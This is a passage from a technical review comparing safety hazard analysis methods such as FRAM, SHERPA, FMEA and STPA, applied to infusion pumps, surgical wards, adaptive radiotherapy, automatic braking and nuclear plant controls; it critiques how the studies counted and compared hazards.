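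Double checks varied even more. By policy, a second nurse should check an infusion before it starts, but policy also discourages that nurse from leaving her own patient. Nurses resolved the conflict by judging the risk. A trainee giving a high-risk drug got a thorough check, while an experienced nurse giving a low-risk one might get a brief confirmation, a check after the infusion had started, or none. Either nurse could insist on a more thorough check if something made her uneasy.

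Furniss and colleagues chose not to classify any of this as good or bad. They regarded it as necessary where the unit's demands conflict, and warned against technology that would remove staff's ability to cope. They argue that a system that blocks every drug without a written prescription could be disastrous in an emergency. The level 5 pump is close to such a system because it starts by itself only if the barcodes match, including the one for the prescription, and a spoken order has no barcode.

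The study also found that when patients on the unit are rushed to a CT scan, staff disconnect all but the most critical infusions. If they don't count insulin among those, this habit would protect the patient in the paused-feed scenario from low blood sugar, although nobody designed it for that purpose. A self-adjusting pump could end the habit, because its appeal is that staff can leave it running.

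The evidence for these practices is limited. The clinicians who explained them also co-wrote the study, and the team did not survey other staff, count how often each practice occurred or compare results for patients. The study therefore gives good reasons why a nurse might skip a check, but a hospital cannot use it to judge whether nurses skip too many. Suspending judgement helped people talk openly about rule-breaking, but the pump's designers still have to decide which practices the pump will permit.

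### Two kinds of FRAM study

In *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022) look back on five of their own studies and distinguish two ways of using FRAM.

In computational FRAM, analysts try to describe the system objectively and, if possible, quantitatively. One research team modelled brain surgery in a southern European hospital with 64 functions. They asked 15 clinicians how much each function varied, turned the answers into probability distributions and ran a simulation to rank each coupling by how likely it was to cause trouble and how many other functions it could affect. Couplings that involved communication ranked highest, and the surgical team agreed on four moments to pause and coordinate. Collecting the data took 320 person-hours.

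Interpretive FRAM, which Sujan and colleagues call "reflexive", assumes that each participant sees a different system. In one study, researchers interviewed 31 people about patients who deteriorate after surgery and used FRAM functions to explore conflicting demands in the interviewees' work. Two analysts may reasonably produce different accounts, which Sujan and colleagues do not consider a flaw. Such differences are acceptable if the aim is to start a team discussion, but they are a problem if the account is to be evidence in a safety case, because a reader could not tell whether a hazard is absent from the ward or just missing from one analyst's account.

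Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the five studies have no data on whether anything improved. In four Scottish hospitals, a FRAM study of blood sampling led to seven proposed improvements, but staff changes and new priorities prevented the hospitals from fully carrying out or evaluating them. In a study of why dentists seldom apply fluoride varnish to children's teeth, the researchers could not rule out that simply interviewing the dentists would have produced similar recommendations.

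Many published studies also stop before analysing functional resonance, the way variations in different functions combine. *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare* (Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 68 studies. All described functions, but only 45 reported anything about how the functions vary, and only 30 about how the variations combine. Only 20 studies (29%) reported on every step, even though the review counted a step if a study addressed any one aspect of it. Researchers also used "variability" in different senses, which makes their results hard to compare.

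Luijcks and colleagues suggest that a study may not need every step if it only aims to understand a process. That is fair, but such a study maps the work without analysing functional resonance. There also seems to be little experience to draw on for human-AI teams. Every diagram in the review included functions carried out by people, but only 25 of the 104 that the reviewers could assess included technological ones.

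### The dispute over Safety-II

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) objects that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. In her 2026 paper, she adds that a purely reactive approach has never existed. Hospitals, for example, do not wait for an outbreak before they sterilise instruments. She is right about the history, since FMEA and HAZOP both exist to find problems before an accident. Furniss and colleagues concede that the contrast between the two approaches may oversimplify, but still find it useful.

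Leveson also objects that "going right" is too vague to define safety. A chemical plant can meet its production quota while polluting its surroundings. If a hospital doubles its infusions from 5,000 to 10,000 a year and deaths rise from one to two, more infusions have gone right even though more people have died. Defining safety by losses, as Leveson does, avoids this problem. The white paper's definition needs at least a rate and a way to weight a death more heavily than a late meal.

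She also objects to learning from success, because people who have had no accidents tend to become overconfident. Operators used the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient. Rasmussen's boundary supports her objection, because a ward cannot tell from a year without accidents how close it is to that boundary.

Defenders reply that this misreads the proposal. *What Safety-II Isn't*, an essay by an advocate who has discussed the idea with groups in aviation and other industries, says that perhaps the most common misconception is that Safety-II is only about success. The essay says Safety-II covers all outcomes, including accidents. Hollnagel and colleagues had already described Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary and told readers to stay alert to the possibility of failure.

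The sharpest disagreement is over whether things go right and wrong "in the same way". Leveson finds the claim hard to understand, because a driver who brakes in time has done something different from one who doesn't. Investigators already know how braking normally works and need to explain the difference.

Yet one of her own cases fits a modest version of the claim. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before an operation. She had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm. This operation was of a new kind that required the drug, but nobody had told her. Studying the nurse's past successes alone would not have revealed the danger, but anyone who knew her usual practice could have asked whether it suited the new operation.

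Investigators also need to know about normal work in order to interpret accidents. Suppose that nurses had skipped the double check in 60% of the infusions that went wrong. That sounds damning, but its meaning depends on how often they skip it in general:

- If they skip it in 40% of all infusions, unchecked infusions are 2.25 times as likely to go wrong as checked ones.
- If they skip it in 60%, the two are equally likely to go wrong.
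- If they skip it in 80%, unchecked infusions go wrong less often, perhaps because nurses save full checks for the risky drugs.

Investigators cannot tell these cases apart using incident reports alone. Leveson is confident that investigators already know how things go right. That confidence is justified for brakes, which engineers designed and tested, but less so for a hospital ward where nurses have worked out their own ways of checking drugs.

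Cooper (2024), in *Rule-6 tames complexity*, disputes a related idea, that accidents emerge unpredictably from complex systems and organisations can only accept this and manage the outcome. Hollnagel and colleagues do not go that far. They wrote that emergence is not magic and that its causes may be passing conditions, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between departments, which investigators have to infer. But a hospital may still be able to control the circumstances that produce them.

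Their claim that nobody can manage safety by imposing constraints on normal work is too strong, because some constraints remove only dangerous options. For example, Leveson describes tubes with different connectors, which prevent staff from attaching a feeding tube to a line meant for medication. However, a pump that cannot start without a written prescription removes a useful option as well as a dangerous one. Telling such constraints apart requires finding out what staff use the option for, and a study like that of Furniss and colleagues can help with this.

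### Is resonance a mechanism or an analogy?

In physics, resonance is a mechanism by which small pushes at one of a structure's natural frequencies build up into large movements. An engineer who knows the structure's mass and stiffness can calculate those frequencies in advance. Hollnagel defines functional resonance "in analogy with" this, as noticeable variability that can arise when several approximate adjustments coincide. FRAM has no counterpart to mass or stiffness, and nothing has to repeat at a particular frequency. Hollnagel describes the method as more qualitative than quantitative, mostly because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers.

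The analogy can still point to a real effect. Suppose that in any given hour, there is a 1 in 10 chance of each of three events: the feed is paused, an important order is still unwritten, and a blood sugar check is late. If these are independent, all three coincide in 1 hour in 1,000. But if the feed is usually paused for a scan, and this raises the chance of each of the other two during a pause to 1 in 2, all three coincide in 25 hours in 1,000. The increase comes entirely from dependence, as it can with failures, without any single variation becoming more extreme. FRAM contributes by prompting analysts to look for dependence among events that nobody would call failures.

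Whether FRAM makes testable predictions depends on how analysts use it. Hollnagel writes that variations can dampen or amplify each other. If analysts do not specify which they expect, any result will fit. The brain surgery simulation produced a ranking that researchers could have compared with later incidents, but Sujan and colleagues describe using it only to choose topics for discussion.

The insulin pump model makes the more specific prediction that during scans, blood sugar checks happen later and staff take longer to write down spoken orders than at other times. A hospital could test this using the times on its charts. If scans make no difference, the couplings in the diagram are wrong. The hospital could run this test before buying the pump, because paused feeds, spoken orders and late checks are already part of the work.

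## What did each method find when applied to the same clinical system?

A hospital choosing a method would want to see several applied to the same clinical system, so that differences in the results came from the methods rather than the wards. Studies of an intensive care unit, a surgical unit and several radiotherapy departments come closest to this. None isolates the effect of the method, because the analysts also consulted different people or drew the system's boundary in different places.

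### Autonomous infusion in intensive care

The SAM project, which provided the setting for the insulin pump scenario, applied FRAM, SHERPA and SMART to infusions in one English intensive care unit. SMART is an NHS Digital approach that sets out hazards in bow-tie diagrams. According to the University of York, the researchers studied the clinical system rather than the technology itself. They wrote four scenarios with different levels of automation to explore how people saw the risks, how clinicians and devices should hand over to each other, and how to investigate an adverse event involving an autonomous device.

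A typical finding from FRAM was that prescriptions are sometimes incomplete and that this works, for good reasons. Furniss and colleagues described one example, spoken orders, in their part of the project.

SHERPA identified errors such as performing the right action on the wrong object. For example, when a patient has many infusions running, a nurse could work out the correct new rate but enter it on the wrong pump.

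The bow-ties highlighted the hazard of a pump wrongly assuming authority, acting when a clinician should be in control. For example, a nurse might take over from the insulin pump while the feed is paused, and the pump might return to automatic control after a restart. A barrier on the left of the diagram could be a rule that only the nurse can hand control back. On the right, a low-glucose alarm could limit the harm if that rule fails.

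Each analysis also missed something that another covered well. Analysts using SHERPA normally break down what people do, so their table has no row for a decision the pump makes by itself. The FRAM team had studied the unit with its existing pumps, so they could show which habits a new pump would disturb, but not how that pump would behave. A bow-tie can centre on the question of authority, but it has no place for the reasons a doctor might leave a prescription unfinished.

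These gaps matter because one accident can involve all three findings. Suppose a doctor tells a nurse to keep the insulin below a certain rate but doesn't write the limit down. The nurse takes over from the automatic control to enter the limit by hand, but enters it on the neighbouring pump. The insulin pump receives no limit and, after some minutes without input, returns to automatic control. SHERPA covers the wrong pump, and the bow-tie covers the return to automatic control. Only the FRAM analysis explains why the nurse was entering a limit by hand, and someone would have to compare all three analyses to notice the connection.

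The project recommended that hazard analysis cover the whole clinical pathway or system. It asked developers to design for situation awareness, handover between clinicians and machines, and variation in how people work. It also recommended training to preserve clinicians' core skills and suggested that hospitals consider new specialist roles for AI. This advice is sensible, but nobody could check whether the hazards on any of the three lists would have occurred, because the fully autonomous pump did not exist.

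### Taking vital signs on a surgical unit

Sujan and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in the 54-bed surgical emergency unit where they used SHERPA. The unit's team had no AI member, so the case is evidence about the methods and not about AI. They studied how staff notice that a patient is deteriorating after surgery and get help in time. The rate of "failure to rescue", in which a patient dies after staff fail to manage the deterioration, ranges from 8% to 18% across surgical settings.

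The same researcher applied both methods. SHERPA drew on four clinical experts, while FRAM drew on workshops and 31 interviews with a much wider group, including porters, managers, radiologists and anaesthetists as well as doctors and nurses.

Both analyses cover the step where a nurse takes a patient's vital signs. The unit's software shows a trigger score based on the patient's condition, and staff call a more senior colleague if the score is high enough.

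In the SHERPA analysis, the experts identified late or missing observations as an error that more staff and equipment would help to prevent. They also thought the nurse might misread or misinterpret the results because the equipment was hard to read or the procedure unclear, and they recommended an up-to-date procedure and competent staff to address this.

For FRAM, the researcher asked whether staff always did the observations the same way, without suggesting that variation was bad. The researcher found that nurses weigh the time set by the protocol against the patient's comfort and condition, and their own workload. A nurse may let a patient sleep, or go first to someone who seems sicker.

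A delay that appears in the SHERPA table as an error may therefore have been a decision. The distinction affects the remedy, because more staff would help a nurse who is too busy to reach the bedside but not one who thinks the patient needs to sleep. However, the FRAM analysis does not establish how long observations can safely be delayed. The hospital would need to compare observation times with patient outcomes to determine that, and neither analysis included such data.

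FRAM also revealed how one part of the work affects others. Prompt observations help staff call for help early, but if nurses often raise concerns unnecessarily, their colleagues respond less and less. Doctors sometimes worry about a patient before the score shows a problem, so they ask for more frequent observations and tell the nurse to call at a lower score than usual. The SHERPA table includes neither pattern. Its rows treat each step as either succeeding or failing, which doesn't fit a call for help that succeeds but makes the next call less effective.

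The methods differ first in how they represent work. SHERPA's task breakdown has eight sub-goals, and the trigger score determines which of them apply. Staff sometimes rightly ignore a high score, because it is normal for that patient or because someone has already called a senior doctor, but this would be awkward to add to the breakdown. In FRAM, the analyst can add a function to cover such cases. For example, if a consultant postpones an operation until the morning, when more staff are available, reassessing the patient overnight becomes a new task.

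SHERPA lets analysts examine a small step, such as selecting a name on a screen, much more closely than FRAM users normally would. One row of the SHERPA table describes a junior doctor who opens the wrong patient's record because of a selection error in the IT system. A hospital about to add an AI tool to the same screen would want to know about this error.

The recommendations differed in kind:

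| | SHERPA | FRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Ensure adequate levels and rely less on agency staff | Use forecasts of demand to move staff where they are needed |
| Communication | Train staff in teamwork and in a standard way of reporting concerns | Provide shared workspaces and reduce barriers between senior and junior staff |
| Monitoring | Enable patients to raise concerns | Create dedicated monitoring roles and consider prediction tools that use machine learning |
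| Planning | Ensure that every patient has a management plan on admission | Agree on admission, with other specialties, how the plan should change if the patient's condition does |

Sujan and colleagues could trace SHERPA's recommendations directly to particular risks, which makes them easier to explain to the managers who pay for them. But most were familiar, such as training and better procedures. The FRAM recommendations involved more of the organisation and were harder to link to any one risk. A project team would also lack the authority to carry out many of them.

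It is hard to say how much of this comes from the methods. A radiologist or a porter knows things about the unit that four clinical experts may not, so the breadth of the FRAM results may partly reflect the breadth of the interviews. The researcher also knew both methods well and could not set aside what they had learned from one analysis while doing the other. Sujan and colleagues call their study a critical reflection and do not claim that either method is better. They also observe that much depends on the analyst. An analyst using SHERPA can trace an unclear procedure to how the hospital writes its procedures, and one using FRAM can concentrate on adding barriers.

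One FRAM suggestion was to add an AI prediction tool to the unit's team. The tool might detect deterioration earlier, but it would also call the same doctors more often. If it wrongly flagged one patient in ten each night, a full unit would have about five extra calls, with only two junior doctors on duty. The analysis had already found that unnecessary concerns weaken the response. This is a good reason to keep the FRAM model after the workshops end, since the hospital could use it to examine the effects of adding the tool.

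### Two methods on the same radiotherapy treatment

There are more studies of radiotherapy, and some of its machines already share decisions with clinicians. In conventional radiotherapy, staff scan the patient, outline the tumour and the organs to protect, and calculate a treatment plan. They then deliver the radiation over several sessions, called fractions.

FMEA was the dominant method in the 62 studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, and only 10% used STPA. Medical physicists took part in 92% of the studies, and in eight they were the only profession from the department involved. The studies that ranked their results yielded 579 high-risk failure modes in the patient's path through treatment, about half of which concerned the treatment sessions themselves.

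The types of remedy help to explain why most added to the department's work. New or changed procedures appeared in 62% of the studies, extra checks in 54% and training in 44%. Very few teams proposed redesigning the process so that the error could not arise. Hindmarsh and colleagues think this is partly because checks are quicker to add, and partly because the problem may originate in hardware or software that only the vendor can change. Similarly, a hospital that buys an AI system can tell clinicians to check the output more carefully but cannot rewrite the model.

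The reviewers had hoped to compare results across studies but found too little overlap. Their tables list only one study in which the analysts applied both FMEA and STPA. That study, *Application of systems and control theory-based hazard analysis to radiation oncology* (Pawlicki, Brown and colleagues, 2016), examined a new form of radiosurgery for the brain. Staff plan the treatment from a cone-beam CT image instead of the usual planning scan, and a camera system follows the patient's surface during treatment.

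The FMEA produced 132 failure modes, eight of which had a risk priority number above 300. The STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 loss scenarios. These are counts of different things, so they do not show which analysis found more.

Pawlicki and colleagues drew ten control loops for the STPA, covering hospital and department management and the vendor's service work as well as treatment design and delivery. When an FMEA team maps the steps of a patient's treatment, a manager's staffing decision or an engineer's service visit doesn't obviously belong to any of them. Analysts using STPA come to include these by asking who controls the people already in the diagram.

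The study by Pawlicki and colleagues was not neutral, since Leveson herself was one of the researchers and Varian, which makes radiotherapy equipment, sponsored the work. The researchers also stopped before turning their scenarios into design requirements, so the study does not show whether the wider scope would have led to better precautions.

### Treating the wrong patient

Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, applied STPA to TomoTherapy, a machine that moves the patient through a ring while a radiation source rotates around them. They continued the analysis as far as requirements and compared their results with an FMEA that an Italian team had published in two parts several years earlier.

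Their worked example is a therapist who starts treatment with the wrong patient on the table. The FMEA had included this. It described a mistake in identification when the therapist calls the patient, gave it a risk priority number of 84, and named the cause as lack of attention. The STPA produced five scenarios for the same event:

- The patient answers to a similar name, the intercom connects to the wrong room, or someone else enters after the right patient has answered.
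- The patient cannot hear the question, cannot speak clearly or does not know the therapist's language.
- Nobody has told the therapist about a last-minute change to the schedule.
- The therapist believes that a colleague has already checked the patient's identity, perhaps because the shift has just changed.
- The intercom has a hardware fault.

The scenarios lead to much more useful precautions than "lack of attention" does. The researchers proposed that each treatment room connect to only one intercom and that the therapist's screen show a photograph of the patient. They also proposed that the machine stay locked until someone scans a wristband that matches the treatment file, a precaution that doesn't depend on anyone being more attentive.

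However, an FMEA table has a column for causes, and a team could write "patients with similar names" in it. An ordinary FMEA of the intercom would also have found the broken cable. STPA added the habit of asking what the therapist believed and why, which kept the analysts from stopping at inattention as the cause.

The wider comparison is weaker. Yamaguchi and Thomas report that the FMEA results mainly concerned physical equipment and individual staff behaviour, while the STPA results also covered software, procedures and patients' circumstances. But the Italian team aimed to improve the quality of the workflow, and its members were physicists and radiation oncologists. Thomas is a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*. The STPA also examined only part of the system in depth. It identified 99 unsafe control actions but reported ten loss scenarios, half of them from the wrong-patient example.

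Yamaguchi and Thomas are inconsistent even about the size of the FMEA, which they give as 104 failure modes in one place and 74 in another. Their breakdown by stage adds up to 104, with 38 for imaging, 36 for planning and 30 for delivery. The figure of 74 matches imaging and planning alone, and would leave out treatment delivery, the stage where the wrong-patient error belongs.

### When software replans the treatment

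In adaptive radiotherapy, software changes the treatment plan to fit the patient's anatomy that day, or even from moment to moment. This makes it the system in these studies that most resembles a human-AI team.

Varian's Ethos machine creates a new plan while the patient lies on the table. It takes a fresh scan, and AI models outline organs such as the bladder and rectum. The software uses the outlines to map the treatment target onto that day's anatomy, then calculates a plan according to fixed priorities. Clinicians correct the outlines and choose which plan to deliver. At the clinic described in *Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis* (Zheng, Cummings and colleagues, 2025), a session typically took 20 to 40 minutes, usually with a radiation oncologist, a physicist and radiation therapists present.

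*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) examined Ethos at a hospital that keeps its treatment records in MOSAIQ, another manufacturer's system. A patient's data also passed through an in-house ordering system, separate programs for outlining and planning, and a dose-checking program. The team identified 119 control actions and 496 unsafe control actions.

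Many of these involved the transfer of information between systems, or manual steps that staff had to take because the systems came from different vendors. For example, a therapist might forget to copy the patient positioning instructions from MOSAIQ into Ethos, or might not know where to enter them. Most hazards of this kind arose before or after the adaptive session, during the first scan, planning or treatment recording. During the session, most unsafe control actions came from people using the Ethos software. An analysis confined to the AI and the clinicians at the console would have left out most of the hazards between different vendors' systems.

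Delay was the most common hazard. Of the unsafe control actions, 448 could lead to delay, 262 could lead to incorrect radiation, and at least 214 could lead to both. Delay matters in adaptive treatment because the patient's organs move during the wait, and the new plan may no longer fit.

The most frequent causes were distraction or accidental omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). The hospital responded by requiring specially trained staff, a team meeting before every adaptive treatment, a physicist's note after it and a review of each session by a second physicist. More automation was the remedy the analysts chose least often. They expected that some of the new steps might become unnecessary once the treatment was routine, but until then the department had more to do in a process where people already felt rushed. The review found the same pattern in studies using FMEA,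 so STPA evidently does not prevent it.

In some ways the analysis had come to resemble an FMEA. To handle the volume, Foote and colleagues sorted recurring causes under 12 labels, such as "complacency" and "lack of experience", and counted how often each appeared. They also set aside 257 unsafe control actions because existing checks would probably detect them. This was practical for a team that met for an hour a month, but Leveson and Thomas warn against this kind of separate listing. Like "lack of attention", a label such as "complacency" gives a designer little to work with.

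FMEA teams have also found hazards between systems. Clinicians at the University Hospital of Würzburg used FMEA before they treated their first patients with Ethos. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the original rankings. The difficulty of adding the dose from a patient's earlier radiotherapy to the new plan ranked second. Entering a treatment concept incorrectly in ARIA, the hospital's record system, from which staff or software then copy it into Ethos, ranked fifteenth. Wrong outlines from the software ranked below the top 20. ARIA and Ethos come from the same manufacturer, so the team had fewer vendor boundaries to examine, but it did not need a control diagram to see that data could go wrong between programs.

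### Where the analysts drew the line

*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) examines software that acts faster than any clinician could. The Synchrony system on Accuray's Radixact machine typically takes X-ray images every three to six seconds. It estimates where the target has moved and shifts the beam to follow it, using movable jaws and metal leaves. For targets that move with breathing, it also monitors the surface of the body. The study describes this as real-time automation rather than AI, but the division of work is similar to that in a human-AI team, because a therapist chooses the settings and supervises while the machine makes the adjustments.

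A group of physicists with experience of hazard analysis worked with clinicians from a large public hospital. They derived 108 unsafe control actions and 595 loss scenarios from 21 control actions. The hospital's clinicians then rated how interesting each scenario was. A scenario was interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to Synchrony, or if it was hard to prevent. The group pursued the top 61 and classed 440 as uninteresting.

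Some of the most interesting scenarios involved settings that don't reach the person who needs them. Staff may adjust the tracking for a patient but not record the settings, or record them in the wrong place. The therapist may also believe that the default settings are good enough. The machine might then stop the beam too often, or allow too much movement before stopping it, even though nothing has broken. The insulin pump's lower limit poses a similar problem.

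The group treated the vendor's algorithms as black boxes because the hospital controls only their settings. The analysts could consider what would happen if the machine had the wrong target position, but they could not explain why its software would get the position wrong. They also left out interactions with the wider hospital, vendors and regulators. Yet the hospital needed evidence from the vendor to judge how well the tracking worked, so one of the actions that followed was to ask whether the vendor would provide more data from each treatment.

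Pawlicki and colleagues had used the same method but included vendor service in their control structure. The contrast suggests that where analysts draw the boundary can matter as much as which method they use. The boundary also affects how long the analysis takes. Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for an analysis as comprehensive as theirs, and every added vendor or department would increase that.

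When clinicians chose scenarios by interest, they tended to pick those related to their recent experience or to a gap they already suspected. This makes good use of their knowledge, but the scenarios a hospital most needs to hear about may be ones its staff find dull because they trust an existing check.

The table below shows what analysts found in these studies. An entry in the last column means the analysts missed or omitted the hazard in that analysis, not that the method could never reveal it.

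| Type of hazard | Found with | Missed or left out with |
|---|---|---|
| Someone omits a step or acts on the wrong object | SHERPA (vital signs not taken, the wrong pump), FMEA and STPA (the wrong patient) | FRAM, which recorded late observations without judging how late is too late |
| A rule does not fit the work, so staff depart from it for good reasons | FRAM (incomplete prescriptions, patients left to sleep) | SHERPA, which recorded late observations as errors |
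| Frequent warnings weaken the response | FRAM (unnecessary concerns about patients) | SHERPA on the same unit |
| A machine acts when a person should be in control | Bow-ties (the pump that assumes authority) | SHERPA, where the task breakdown covers only what people do |
| Information goes astray between systems | STPA (MOSAIQ to Ethos), FMEA (ARIA to Ethos) | No direct comparison |
| Settings go astray between colleagues | STPA (tracking settings for Synchrony) | No direct comparison |
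| Managers or vendors' service staff make unsafe decisions | STPA (the radiosurgery study) | STPA (the Synchrony study, which set a narrower boundary) |
| The vendor's software produces a wrong result | FMEA (wrong outlines from Ethos) | STPA (the Synchrony study, for the causes inside the software) |

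## Does any method reliably find more hazards?

Outside hospitals, engineers have made more direct comparisons on cars, trains and nuclear plants. These help test the common claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more.

Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more hazards than other methods. One team compared it with the fault tree analysis used to certify Japan's H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned cargo spacecraft, and concluded that STPA identified all the same causes, plus others in software and system design. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis for systems of interacting software. However, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that the people who had compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had either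 developed STPA or worked with its developers. Such people are probably better at STPA than at the method they compare it with.

### What counts as one hazard?

Comparisons often start with a count of findings, but the unit being counted differs between methods. For the paused feed in the insulin pump scenario, an FMEA team could write a single row saying that the pump receives no information about the pause. Analysts using STPA could write one unsafe control action and three loss scenarios: no signal reports the pause, the pump's lower limit is based on a running feed, and the nurse expects the patient back sooner. If they wrote separate unsafe control actions for a CT scan, an MRI scan and an X-ray, they would have three actions and nine scenarios without finding anything new.

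The order of the analyses also matters because the second can build on the first, as may have happened with STPA-Teaming. Researchers can avoid this by giving each method to a different analyst who has not seen the other's results, but then they cannot tell whether a difference comes from the method or the analyst. They can also rotate several groups through different systems and methods, but this takes more people.

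### A car that brakes by itself

Sulaman and colleagues used a different analyst for each method to study a system that warns a driver about an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA. Beer, who had 20 years of industry experience, then applied FMEA using the same documents, without seeing the STPA results. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that they had spent about the same time.

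The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Sulaman matched the two lists, and Beer checked the matches and added one. Their diagram shows 13 hazards found with both methods, 9 only with STPA and 8 only with FMEA. But their detailed list matches 11 STPA hazards to 13 FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to cover two FMEA hazards each. That leaves 11 hazards found only with STPA, so its lead in unique hazards is one by the diagram and three by the list.

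Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type, putting some in more than one category. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Type of hazard | Only with STPA (11) | Only with FMEA (8) | With both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

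The FMEA found five software hazards that the STPA missed, although some advocates of STPA had written that methods such as FMEA cannot identify software errors. The results for interaction hazards fit the theory behind STPA better, but a difference of two is too small to prove much. STPA had a clearer advantage in explaining causes. Its list was more detailed and more often included missing or delayed signals.

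In three of the hazards found only with STPA, the car brakes unnecessarily. They differ mainly in which part of the system sends the false signal. Under the definition in the *STPA Handbook*, these would be one hazard with three causes. Counting this way would shorten the STPA list, and perhaps the FMEA list too.

Neither list includes any human errors. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input. But a driver who intervenes during automatic braking deactivates the system for that emergency. An analyst interested in the driver would at least have asked what happens if the driver then brakes too gently.

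### An experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly assigned 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to three groups of seven. They rotated the methods among the groups, and each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Groups therefore could not carry over their findings from one method to the next. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis.

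Their task was to identify safety requirements for the software. The researchers measured how many requirements each method produced ("recall"), how many types of requirement these covered, and how long the work took:

| Average per analysis | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Coverage of types | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in recall are weaker evidence for STPA than they seem, although Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the differences in effectiveness between all three methods were statistically significant. Recall normally means the share of everything there is to find, but nobody knew how many requirements there were, so the researchers divided each method's requirements by the total reported with all three. The unrounded averages add up to exactly 1, which suggests that they added the three lists together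 without removing duplicates, or that there were none. "Recall" here is in effect each method's share of all the requirements the students wrote down, and it doesn't show whether the longest list contained the requirements on the others.

The STPA groups' average share was about 36% larger than the FMEA groups', but they also worked 23% longer, so their advantage per minute was about 10%. However, the STPA groups used almost all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

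STPA also covered only slightly more types of requirement than FMEA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based their list of types partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. The experiment produced only nine group reports, three for each method, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. It is some evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA, but it doesn't show whether experienced teams would too.

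### Two faults at nuclear plants

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared six methods on digital control systems in nuclear plants. Its team described the work at a public meeting, transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

One part of the comparison was a blind test. EPRI knew of a plant where an emergency cooling system had turned itself off whenever operators tried to start it for a routine test. A steam turbine drives the system's pump, and the fault developed as follows:

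1. A closed steam valve leaked, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute (rpm). The operators did not know this because their display showed the flow of water but not the turbine's speed.
2. The operators started the system. The software was designed to wait for a signal that the steam valve had begun to open, and to cut off the steam if the turbine reached 1,000 rpm before that signal arrived.
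3. From a standstill, the turbine could not reach 1,000 rpm before the signal. From 700 rpm it could, so the software shut it down.

EPRI's engineers said everything had worked as designed. A committee member objected that the valve had leaked, but the designers had expected leaks and had added the shutdown to protect the turbine. They had not foreseen that the shutdown would also stop the turbine when the reactor needed cooling water.

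EPRI gave two MIT researchers, John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, a diagram of the system without telling them what had happened. Within about three days they returned a list of possible causes that included the real one. This is better evidence than a count of hazards, because the fault had occurred and the analysts did not know about it. Thomas was a colleague of Leveson's and later co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, so the test shows what experts can do with STPA. A very long list might include the right answer by luck, so a fair score would have to account for the wrong answers too.

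The engineers told the committee that an FMEA or a fault tree would not have revealed this cause. They may be right, but they already knew what the cause was. A fair comparison would have given the same diagram to experts in those methods who didn't know the cause.

The older methods did better in a second example. Pumps that supplied cooling water to a plant's condenser depended on two communication modules in the same cabinet. One module failed, and a technician removing it dropped a screw. The screw short-circuited the board that connected the modules and disabled the other module. Valves closed, and the plant lost two pumps and shut down.

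People with about 30 years of experience had left a failure of that board out of their FMEA of the system. The fault tree showed that losing both modules would shut down the plant, and a HAZOP showed that a fault in the board could disable both at once. But the team did the HAZOP after seeing the fault tree results, specifically to find out whether it would reveal the reported event. They also needed a trained facilitator to take them through the method at least twice.

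None of the analyses was complete. In the blind test example, the team worked through only one of four control actions in detail, because completing every method on every example would have made their report 500 or 600 pages long. They concluded that no single method clearly achieved completeness with a reasonable amount of work. They suggested, among other things, using a fault tree to find which equipment behaviour would endanger the plant, then STPA to find how the control system could cause it.

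### A more recent test in Finland

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) applied STPA to a backup cooling system for spent fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant. The plant's existing risk model included an FMEA with 40 failure modes in 27 components, and a separate analysis with four operator errors. Koivisto could identify all of these failure modes and errors with STPA. This supports the first half of the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more.

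The support for "and more" is weaker. STPA described human errors in more detail. The existing model gave a single probability that operators would either not recognise that they needed the system or not operate it correctly, whereas STPA separated possible reasons for a mistake, such as wrong instructions or a mistaken view of the situation. But Koivisto concluded that STPA seemed to offer little benefit for the extra time it took, and thought FMEA was probably more effective for single component failures.

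STPA's advantages were hard to show on this system because it is simple, has no automatic control and had already been analysed by other methods. A pump that adjusts itself to each patient would be a better test. Even for this system, the experts Koivisto consulted valued the control diagram, which brought together information from many documents and gave people from different disciplines something to discuss.

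### Would another team find the same hazards?

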